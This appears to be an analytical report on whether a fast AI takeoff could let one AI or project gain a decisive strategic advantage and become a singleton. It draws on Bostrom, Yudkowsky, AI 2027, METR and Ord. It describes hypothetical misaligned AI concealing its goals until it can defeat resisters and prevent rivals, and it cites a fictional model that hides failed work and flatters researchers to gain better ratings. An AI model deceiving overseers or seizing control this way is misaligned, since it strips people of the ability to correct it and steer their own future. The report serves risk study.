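# Singleton Formation as the Endpoint of Sudden AI Takeover

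## Superintelligence, fast takeoff and decisive advantage

In a sudden AI takeover, an artificial intelligence far more capable than people quickly seizes control of the world and keeps it. In most versions of this scenario, the AI becomes a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

In the usual account, a company builds an AI that is about as good at AI research as the company's own staff and has it develop its replacement. Each new system does this job better than the last, and within days or months the company has one far more capable than any human. At that pace, even a short delay leaves competitors far behind in capability. The system's goals differ from those its makers intended, and it hides the difference while people can still switch it off. Once it can win, it defeats anyone who resists, prevents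 anyone from building a competitor, and rules from then on.

### Where the account came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good considered a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than its human makers could, and the better machine could do the same again. Good called the result an intelligence explosion, and the loop that drives it is now called recursive self-improvement. He attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The takeover account describes what happens when that condition fails.

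Good's machine is now called a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the narrow example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that went in three days from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human, without seeing any human games. A superintelligence would outmatch people in science, business and war roughly as AlphaGo Zero does in Go. MIRI, which has argued for longer than almost anyone that superintelligence would be deadly, expects AI to pass the human level without stalling there, partly because of hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power can be a matter of connecting ten times as many chips.

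The science fiction author Vernor Vinge popularized Good's idea in the 1990s as "the Singularity". According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on whether one actor could use AI to dominate the world, the early AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky was predicting as early as 2001 that superintelligence would lead to human extinction if left unchecked, and he thought the rise to superintelligence might take days or even hours. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast Good's passage as a question about returns on investment, asking how fast intelligence grows when a mind reinvests it in making itself smarter. Part of the paper considers whether an explosion would be local (confined to one project) or distributed over many.

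Most of the account's present vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares then took the account to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which includes a story of how a takeover might happen. In one episode, a virus causes hundreds of rare cancers, and the superintelligence knows that people will turn to it for cures. According to the review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* in The Argument, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they are not predicting this particular plot. They claim that the smartest entity around has many ways to win, including ways no human has thought of. This makes the account hard to test, because showing that one route would fail does not refute the general claim, and the general claim itself offers little to check.

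### Misalignment, takeover and disempowerment

An AI is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers or humanity want. The problem arises because developers train modern AI systems instead of programming their goals line by line. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, gives a mild example. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, writes down principles for its model and trains the model on them, but cannot check whether the model has adopted them. The model tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few rigged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed at a task in order to get a better rating. People can correct a system like that, but a misaligned superintelligence might not let them. For this reason, MIRI expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods.

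Takeover means that AI gains control of the world against people's will, for instance by disabling the major armies and then dictating terms. Disempowerment is a broader term for humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether or not people die. Humanity would be disempowered, for example, if machines fed and housed everyone in comfort but nobody could ever again overrule a machine's decision.

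### How fast is fast?

Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff, over decades or centuries, from a moderate one over months or years and a fast one over minutes to days. Usage has since changed, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* puts a fast takeoff at hours to weeks and a slow one at months to years. In this report, "fast takeoff" means a rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days to months, because the takeover account works with any rise in that range.

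Bostrom's reason for expecting speed starts from an equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for a reading group on the book, gives as:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance is constant and humans supply a steady effort, intelligence grows linearly. If the AI supplies the effort instead, in proportion to its own intelligence, growth is exponential. Growth is faster than exponential if recalcitrance also falls as the system gets smarter, but linear again if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. So an AI doing its own research leads to an intelligence explosion only if the remaining improvements don't get harder too quickly.

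Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point where the system's own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. Below crossover, the feedback exists but can be too weak to call an explosion. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example in which Google makes web search 10% faster. If its employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, Google would save 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement would arrive sooner by about that much.

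Bostrom thought effort would rise, because an AI near human level would attract money and talent. He also thought recalcitrance might well fall, since the new system could read the whole internet or run on far more hardware. A good reply, raised in discussion of the guide, is that a project would have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. Today's language models support this reply, since they read roughly an internet's worth of text at the start of their training. The guide breaks Bostrom's argument into ten steps and does not accept it. It identifies as most controversial the claim that, before crossover, either outside effort alone produces explosive growth or crossover is already close. The economist Robin Hanson has long questioned whether a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. The writer Kevin Kelly expects faster thinking to be limited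 by slower processes that thinking cannot speed up.

*AI 2027* measures the loop with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take, so it already accounts for some of Kelly's bottlenecks. Research also has diminishing returns. Suppose ordinary research halves the cost of training a given model every year, and would hit its limits after five to ten more years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days, and research reaches the same limits after 18 to 37 days. A takeoff can therefore be very fast and still stop early. How far it goes depends heavily on how much room for improvement is left when it begins.

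Another reason for caution about the hours-to-weeks version is that Yudkowsky and others developed it while thinking of AI as explicit programs, closer to an old chess engine, that could rewrite themselves without lengthy training. Large language models need long training runs, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* concludes that a takeoff based on them would take months to years.

### Decisive strategic advantage

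A decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom defined it, is a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder completely dominate the world if it tried. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the level required depends on the period, since a weapon that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. An AI that could destroy civilization, but would destroy itself in the process, would not have a decisive strategic advantage because it could not dominate anything.

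The standard example of a decisive advantage is the American atomic monopoly after 1945, which the United States did not use to attack the Soviet Union. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that a country that has nuclear weapons, and knows its rival will have them next year, can either strike now and win or give up its lead and live through a cold war. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike. Several senior officers also argued for preventive war, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower recoiled from the likely deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

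The advantage may not even have been decisive. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the next instalment of the reading guide, one reader objected that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and had recovered, so losing a few cities would hardly have defeated it. KatjaGrace argued that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that no small group inside it could have dominated the planet by the same route, which seems to me the more important point for AI. Other readers cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred men. But the Spaniards also had many local allies, and carried diseases to which their opponents had no immunity.

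A single AI project would need a very large jump in capability to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose a thousandfold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a ten-thousandfold rise would leave it with a modest share of world output. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional.

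The faster the takeoff, the larger the capability gap that a given lead time produces. Lead time is how long the second-placed project needs to reach the leader's present capability. In *AI 2027*, the other companies trail OpenBrain by three to nine months. If the lead is six months and the climb from human level to superintelligence takes five years, the runner-up is a tenth of the climb behind. If the climb takes six weeks, the leader finishes it months before the runner-up reaches human level. This is the main reason *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* considers a decisive lead less likely in a slow takeoff, where several projects may be climbing at once.

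### AI in December 2026

Bostrom could only guess how near crossover was. Researchers now have rough measurements, which people interpret very differently. The best known come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

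METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Work inside companies also looks harder than the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times the horizon OpenAI sees on its own internal tasks and 41 times Google's. Models' judgment also lags behind their coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America also reported.

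In a second publication, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a multiplier of 1.7 from AI alone. On a crude reading, removing the AI would cut the pace by about 40%, which is close to crossover but still short of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports from the same assessment that METR observed no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from growing.

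Lifland and colleagues are from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup this large by November at under 4%. They now all expect that AI a company would prefer to the best human research staff will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) projects superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which she calls a naive extrapolation. Both forecasts rely heavily on the METR assessment, but outsiders cannot check its most important number because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

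Suppose the forecasters are right that by 2028 one company will have a superintelligence and its nearest rival will be six months behind. The United States once led the world in nuclear weapons by several years, but by 1960 there were two superpowers. Would a decisive lead in AI instead result in one agent ruling everything?

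## What a singleton is

A singleton, in the political sense Bostrom (2005) gave the word in *What is a Singleton?*, is a world order with a single agency at the top. The paper lists two powers this agency would have. It could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

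A singleton must have both powers but need not use them. An agency that could redraw every border on Earth but leaves them unchanged still controls territory in Bostrom's sense. His definition also does not depend on how the agency came to power, what it wants, or whether it is an AI.

### From world republic to moral code

A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine would also be one if nobody else could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom also includes a "transcending upload", which his *Existential Risks* (2002) describes as a human mind that is transferred to a computer and then makes itself smarter and smarter while everyone else stays at a roughly human level.

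Other variants have no ruler. All sufficiently advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values, and Bostrom counts those values, together with everyone who holds them, as an agency. A moral code might also enforce itself, for example by telling its followers to trade only with each other. If a tenth of the world follows the code, a holdout loses a tenth of his possible trading partners and may not care, but losing nine-tenths of them would ruin him. As long as followers can catch cheats, everyone else will join out of self-interest.

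Bostrom also requires the code to be detailed enough to coordinate the whole society's actions. Agreement on values alone may not achieve this, since two countries that both want peace can still arm themselves out of fear of each other. The requirement also excludes a world that is stagnant but uncoordinated. *Existential Risks* considers the possibility that progress stops permanently without a world government, perhaps because no region can build institutions that support growth. This stagnation could last as long as any dictatorship, but the world would not be a singleton because nobody could decide to end it.

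According to Bostrom, all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Pablo, who created the EA Forum's entry on the term, similarly requires humanity to behave roughly like a coherent agent. This test is looser than requiring the two powers. If every country kept a disarmament treaty, humanity would be behaving quite coherently. But if any large country could still withdraw and rearm, there would be no singleton, because no agency could prevent threats to the arrangement.

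### One agency with many members

A singleton can contain a great deal of disagreement. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) requires only that it have some procedure for solving its internal coordination problems. A liberal democracy has one, even though its citizens want different things and vote against each other. Bostrom lists a stable alliance of leading powers as another possible form, and such an alliance might have no capital or head of state.

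Bostrom also warns against picturing a singleton as a huge, rigid, ever-expanding bureaucracy. Some would be like that, but others might enforce a few basic rules and otherwise leave people alone, perhaps without anyone noticing that they exist. A singleton could even allow risky social experiments, because it could step in later if one threatened its constitution.

A singleton is not bad by definition either. Bostrom thought that a good one could solve problems that independent states never will, but that a bad one would ruin a whole civilization at once. *Singleton*, a LessWrong wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, mentions in passing that a singleton might wipe out civilization as soon as it comes to power. It would then have no people to govern, but it would still decide what happened to the land, the factories and the rest of the planet.

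### World governments, hegemons and monopolists

People often use "singleton" to mean a world government, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines as all humankind united under one common political authority. Stuart Armstrong's *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments* treats the terms as equivalent, but a commenter corrected him by pointing out that a singleton could be a self-enforcing moral code, which would need no government. A world government could also fail to be a singleton. In 1860, the United States government had courts, taxes and an army, but it needed four years of war to keep eleven states from leaving. A world government that could not be sure of winning such a war would lack the power to prevent threats.

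A hegemon is the strongest state in a world of independent states. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had greater advantages than any other great power in modern history. But it could not stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006, and Russia kept enough warheads to destroy every large American city.

A monopolist controls a market, and usually has a government above it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides which countries it may sell them to. For much the same reason, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note on how the first project to build human-level AI might come to rule the world, considers a private company the least likely kind of project to do so. Its government starts with far more military power, can watch what the company does, and can take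 it over. The term "strategic monopoly" causes some confusion because it can mean something much closer to a singleton than to ASML's position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a warning that a state with a strategic monopoly through AI could reshape the world as it liked.

A singleton is hardest to distinguish from the holder of a decisive strategic advantage. The holder still has to disarm the armies and shut down its rivals' laboratories, and it may lose its chance if it waits, as the United States lost its atomic monopoly. A singleton already has control and can stop anyone from catching up.

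An agent with a decisive advantage may also decide not to rule. Walker's *Superintelligent takeover*, which summarizes a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, attributes American restraint in the 1940s to "quintessentially human considerations", which might not restrain an AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled atomic energy and the Americans would eventually have given up their bombs. The Soviet Union rejected it. Forethought points out that a victorious AI project could likewise give power back, for instance by publishing its models. *Superintelligence* concerns a machine that would not give power back, but *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) objects that a singleton may still not form, because even a power with a superintelligence may not get far enough ahead.

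A singleton must also be safe from its own members, not just from foreign rivals. Amadori and colleagues doubt that a state that won an AI race could be sure of staying internally stable. A state that had conquered the world would not be a singleton if its generals could overthrow it the following year.

### Four hard cases

A state might dominate the world's economy and oceans but tolerate a small neighbor with fifty nuclear missiles. If it has no defense against the missiles, it is not a singleton, no matter how much of the world obeys it, because it cannot prevent an external threat to its existence. But it could have both powers a singleton needs if it is able to disable all fifty missiles in a minute and leaves the neighbor alone only because an invasion isn't worth the trouble. An observer might be unable to tell these two cases apart even after decades.

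Governments might build a machine that only enforces a treaty against building superintelligence. If it could stop every violation and every attempt to switch it off, it could prevent threats to its supremacy. Whether it also controlled its domain would depend on whether it did nothing else by choice or because it couldn't. It would have that control if it could impose taxes on the whole world but chose not to. If it could only disable computer chips, governments would go on deciding taxes and borders, and the machine would be supreme on one subject, which is less than Bostrom's definition requires. If the governments could amend the treaty and the machine had to obey, the highest authority would be the governments acting together, with the machine as their police force.

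A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested something similar, a "non-sovereign singleton" that would deal only with threats to humanity's survival and might leave countries free to fight each other. The commenter noted that an organization can collect taxes without being a state. The medieval Catholic Church apparently took a tenth of peasants' incomes across kingdoms that were often at war. But the Church could not prevent threats to its position, such as Henry VIII's seizure of its English monasteries in the 1530s. The commenter was unsure whether a non-sovereign singleton could do better, for example by stopping a country at war from developing a microbe that would kill everyone.

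A million copies of one AI might run all the world's armies, factories and ministries. Together they would have both of a singleton's powers, but they would be a singleton only if they also formed a single agency, and identical code does not guarantee this. Copies that all want the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible share a goal, but if each copy wants to be the one in charge, their goals conflict and no copy is safe from the others. Copies that disagree could still form one agency if they all accepted a way to settle disputes.

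The remaining case is a government that rules all of Earth while independent colonies exist in space. It controls its own domain but cannot prevent threats from the colonies, and Bostrom explicitly says it would not be a singleton. Nor would it be one if an alien civilization were within reach. The universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

A Mars base of forty people that would run out of spare parts within a year is not meaningfully independent, because Earth could overrule it by canceling a launch. Earth would have less control over a colony that builds its own rockets. *The Future of Human Evolution* suggests that a singleton could send out only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and require them to give their descendants the same desire. The singleton could also postpone colonizing space until it knew how to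 do this reliably.

### Does supremacy come in degrees?

Bostrom describes a singleton in absolute terms, as able to prevent "any threats". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) is just as strict about decisive strategic advantage, which it redefines as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by an opponent. The EA Forum's entry on decisive advantage suggests that domination may mean being safe from future attacks as well as existing ones.

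No agent could know that it met this standard. To check, it would need a list of every possible move, including those that depend on physics nobody has discovered. Even a superintelligence might have a flaw in its code, or might one day meet aliens with better weapons. If supremacy has to be absolute, there may never be a singleton, and nobody could identify one.

It is more useful to ask how likely an agency is to lose its supremacy in a given period. If the risk is 1% a year, the agency has a 37% chance of staying supreme for a century. If the risk is 0.01% a year, it has a 99% chance of staying supreme for a century and a 90% chance for a thousand years. The risk could also fall over time. If it were 1% in the first century and halved in every century after that, the total risk over the whole future would be less than 2%. Bostrom's plan for space colonies is similar. The singleton would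 check new colonists more strictly as technology improved, so that the probability of a defection approached zero.

Supremacy varies in how much it controls and how secure it is. A machine that can only disable chips might be nearly impossible to overthrow but control very little. Alexander the Great's empire was enormous but insecure, and his generals broke it up after he died.

If supremacy comes in degrees, a hegemon and a singleton differ only in how secure they are and how much they control. The difference is still very large. Russia could destroy the United States, a hegemon, in an afternoon, while a singleton would have no rival capable of destroying it. The exact threshold for being a singleton matters little to the takeover account, because people living under an AI with a 90% chance of ruling for a thousand years would have no realistic hope of outlasting it.

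### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom ended his paper with the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought it more likely true than not. The hypothesis has no time limit, so another thousand years of independent states would not refute it.

One of his reasons is that political units have grown larger over time, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also multinational organizations and regional alliances. If this trend continues, there will eventually be only one unit. Another reason is that better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control would all make it easier to rule the whole world and stay in power, although Bostrom thought that cryptography might make centralized control harder. People might also come to want a singleton, especially after a catastrophe. The League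 of Nations and the United Nations were each founded after a world war. But if people judged that a singleton's disadvantages outweighed its benefits, they might successfully resist it.

The historical argument is weak. Large political units have often broken up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, mostly because colonial empires dissolved. Past mergers are also a poor guide to whether all countries would merge into a world state. Groups have often united against a common enemy, as Western Europe and North America did against the Soviet Union, but a world state would include every country and so have no outside enemy to unite against.

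*The Future of Human Evolution* contains a further objection, although Bostrom directed it at people who expect evolution to keep leading somewhere good because it has produced increasingly complex and coordinated life. He replied that past progress may have been luck, and that even a reliable trend can end. Both doubts apply equally well to political integration. Bostrom did hedge, writing that a singleton is the logical culmination "if this trend continues", and he advised against judging its prospects by the international politics of the moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that scholars of world government still disagree about whether the movement toward a world state is inevitable or reversible.

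An AI takeover would not depend on this trend. Bostrom also argued that an agency whose breakthrough in AI or in building machines atom by atom gave it a decisive lead could use its superior technology to keep everyone else from catching up. If he was right, one AI could form a singleton in a world divided into 193 states, without any of them agreeing to it.

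## How a decisive advantage becomes control of the world

The argument that one AI could do this has four premises:

1. One project gets far ahead of all the others in capability.
2. Its lead turns into real-world power before anyone catches up.
3. Whoever holds that power, which may be the AI itself, uses it to take over.
4. The resulting control is stable.

The first two premises describe a decisive strategic advantage, and the last two describe how it leads to a singleton. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, a singleton has a 66% chance of forming this way. If each has a 70% chance, the chance of a singleton falls to 24%. So someone can find every step fairly plausible and still think the conclusion is unlikely.

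In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared how far behind the first country the second was in acquiring six strategically important technologies. The gap was about a month for putting a person in space and about five years for missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. Given gaps like these, he thought it highly unlikely that two projects would go through a takeoff lasting only days at the same time.

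Even if two takeoffs overlap, the runner-up may be too late. In Bostrom's example, going from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, and one project starts six months before the next. Each project takes nine months to reach crossover, where the AI's own work starts to drive its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before the runner-up reaches crossover.

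### What a lead is worth

For a lead to become overwhelming, capability has to double in much less time than the runner-up needs to catch up. If both projects grow exponentially at the same pace, the leader's capability divided by the runner-up's is:

ratio = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Counting a month as four weeks, this gives:

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
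| 3.6 months | 1.2 times | 3.2 times |
| One month | 2 times | 64 times |
| One week | 16 times | about 17 million times |

A doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the recent pace of METR's time horizons, although a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable in other ways. At that pace, a project with a month's lead is barely ahead. A six-month lead might be enough to win a market, but probably not a war against everyone else. Leads this short produce enormous capability ratios only when capability doubles in weeks.

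*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) defines generation time as the time it takes an AI to help build its successor. How quickly capability can double depends partly on this time. If training a new model takes three months, a six-month lead is two generations. The leader is then four times as capable if each generation doubles capability, and a hundred times as capable if each generation multiplies it by ten. A few large jumps can therefore produce as big a lead as many quick small ones. Some improvements need no training run, because an AI could rewrite the software around a model, such as its tools and memory, in hours. It is unclear how much a project could improve this way before it had to train a new model.

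### Faster and slower than exponential

If growth is exponential, the ratio between the two projects never changes. With any other kind of growth, it does. Ord starts from the equation that most recent models of an intelligence explosion use, in which *A* is capability and *k* is a constant:

rate of change of *A* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Growth is exponential when *r* is 1 and linear when *r* is 0. With linear growth, a lead matters less over time. Suppose each project gains one unit of capability a month and one starts six months before the other. A year after it starts, the leader has twice the runner-up's capability (12 units to 6), but after five years it has only 1.1 times as much (60 to 54).

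When *r* is greater than 1, capability approaches infinity at a definite date, and the ratio of the leader's capability to the runner-up's grows without limit. If *r* is 2, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before that date. Suppose the leader is six months ahead. When it has six months left, the runner-up has twelve, so the leader is twice as capable. With a month left, it is seven times as capable, and with a day left, about 180 times. Capability can't actually become infinite, and Ord expects something to stop the process before that date, but the gap could be huge by then.

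Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. In one such case, the number of times capability has doubled grows exponentially. Suppose that number doubles every six months and the leader is six months ahead. When the leader's capability has doubled ten times, the runner-up's has doubled five times, so the leader is 32 times as capable. Six months later, the leader has reached twenty doublings and the runner-up ten, so the leader is about a thousand times as capable.

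Economists calculate *r* as 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much additional researchers contribute to progress, allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The ratio widens if λ is larger than β. But Ord points out that models that apply this formula to AI usually measure efficiency, meaning how much work an AI does on the same hardware. A ratio of 64 in such a model is like having 64 times as many workers who are no smarter than before.

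His main result makes the most explosive cases less likely. Capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero, however much each generation improves on the last. Once a project can't shorten the generation time any further, growth faster than exponential would probably end. A project that still needs weeks to train each model would never reach the last-day ratio of 180.

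Progress may also reach a ceiling. In that case a runner-up with the same methods reaches it six months after the leader, and the two are equal again. The leader therefore has to use its advantage within those six months or lose it.

### When everyone speeds up

These calculations treat the lead time as fixed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made the same assumption in 2019, when he argued that even a slower takeoff could produce a decisive advantage.

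He supposed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could probably have conquered the world. HMS *Warrior*, an iron-hulled steamship launched in 1860, could have beaten any warship of 1850, and navies kept making their own fleets obsolete for decades afterward. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a thirty-year lead shrinks to between three years and about four months, and technology projects often have leads that long.

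No country got thirty years ahead of the others during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo argued that this was because spies and imitators had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from. A single company might only have to keep its secrets for a few years.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage) withdraws a key part of this argument, which confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has found, which puts it three years ahead. If the whole field then works ten times faster, the leader's rivals will find 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would now need 3,000 secret ideas.

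Kokotajlo compares the projects to identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. The same happens with the projects if each keeps all its ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

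Faster progress helps the leader only to the extent that other projects do not speed up too. With a six-month lead and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the leader is 3.2 times as capable as the runner-up. Suppose each project speeds up tenfold once its own AI is good enough. The leader speeds up six months before the runner-up, so the lead stays at six months and the ratio eventually rises to about 100,000. If a public breakthrough instead speeds everyone up tenfold on the same day, the lead shrinks to about 18 days, but the doubling time also shrinks tenfold, so the ratio stays at 3.2.

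Kokotajlo thought that even in a takeoff lasting several years, a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. In his view, the company would not have to fight the United States, because it might gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". When a commenter suggested that spying would not speed up as much as AI research, Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, but did not know if it was enough to offset the shrinking lead. Christiano doubted that a company could get so far ahead, but accepted that a major world power might.

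This leaves a narrower case than Kokotajlo's original one. In a slow takeoff, a state or a company that does much of the world's AI research itself might win a decisive advantage, but an ordinary front-runner whose secrets put it a few months ahead probably would not.

### From capability to power

Being 64 times as capable as its nearest rival would not make an AI 64 times as powerful. The smartest people in a country rarely run it, and a lead in mathematics or programming doesn't provide military force. KatjaGrace notes that all the copies of an AI together could be far more capable than the rest of humanity without having a decisive advantage, because different people might be using them for different purposes. New technologies usually spread to many users in this way, because an inventor can make more money by selling a technology than by keeping it.

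The present distribution of power also gives some reason for doubt. People differ greatly in wealth, companies in revenue and countries in strength, but a single person, company or country rarely holds 80% of the total. But humans hold nearly all the power among animals, mainly because they are more intelligent. An AI might rule the world if its lead over its rivals is like that of humans over chimpanzees, but it probably won't if its lead is like that of one company over another.

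An AI might not need most of the world's resources to take control. In the discussion of KatjaGrace's guide, one reader suggested that defeating a few well-chosen targets, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, would be enough. Christiano replied that AI looks better suited to making things than to fighting, and that governments would more likely seize a dominant company's assets than lose their own to it. But he said that if AI research suddenly became by far the most valuable activity in the world, a small company's share of the world's resources might jump from 0.01% to 90%. He thought this was not too likely, and that governments could make it less likely by anticipating it.

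*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, by Luuk (2026), uses simulations to estimate how much intelligence speeds up discovery. Each simulated agent tests hypotheses to find useful discoveries, but most hypotheses don't produce any. More intelligent agents pick the best available hypothesis more often, instead of a random one, but a test takes the same time for every agent.

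Suppose one hypothesis in ten is useful. An ordinary agent that picks the best one 10% of the time, and otherwise guesses, succeeds in 19% of its tests. A superintelligent agent that picks the best one 90% of the time succeeds in 91%, so it makes discoveries about five times as fast. Its advantage grows if useful hypotheses are rarer, but never beyond ninefold, because 90% is nine times 10%. In Luuk's six scenarios, the superintelligent agent was 1.8 to 8.9 times as fast.

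The ninefold limit depends on the assumption that an ordinary researcher picks the best idea a tenth of the time. If the true figure were one in a thousand, the limit would be 900-fold. A real superintelligence could also run many experiments at once, or replace some with computer simulations. Luuk's result about delays is more convincing. When each test took a hundred times as long, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed about 95 times as long to finish. In a digital setting, adding steps that required lengthy authorization reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8, because greater intelligence does not shorten the wait for approval.

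Delays like these are a serious problem for an AI trying to take over within two weeks, the longest period Luuk counts as fast, but they matter less to one with a six-month lead. Luuk also accepts that an AI could move quickly if it already knew enough to do terrible damage, or if every important step were digital. A cyberattack may take hours, while winning elections or cornering the market for computer chips would probably take longer than the lead lasts.

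Nuclear weapons are perhaps the hardest obstacle, because a country that can retaliate after any attack is very difficult to conquer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the worry that an advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defense. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart both, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others cited in the paper expect espionage to make any such advantage short-lived.

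If Fearon is right, a state could be years ahead in AI and still be unable to conquer a nuclear power. But deterrence works by threatening what the attacker values. A misaligned AI might not care how many people died in the retaliation, as long as enough data centers and power stations survived to keep it running.

### Would the leader use it?

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for four years and did not use it to conquer other countries. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* explains why people in such a position might hold back and why an AI might not.

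One reason is that people get less out of each additional dollar or square mile, so they avoid bets that could cost them everything. Bostrom's examples are a person who won't stake all her money on an even chance of doubling it, and a state that won't risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. Both bets only break even on average, so an agent that didn't mind risk would have no reason to take them either. A clearer test is a choice between a guaranteed 1% of the world's resources and a 10% chance of getting all of them. Most people would take the 1%, which would make them extremely rich. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and valued the trillionth as much as the first, would gamble, because it would get ten times as many on average.

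People also don't always try to get as much of what they want as they can. Some stop when they have enough, and some won't commit murder whatever the reward. They may doubt that a takeover would go as planned, since revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. A superintelligence might be better at predicting the result.

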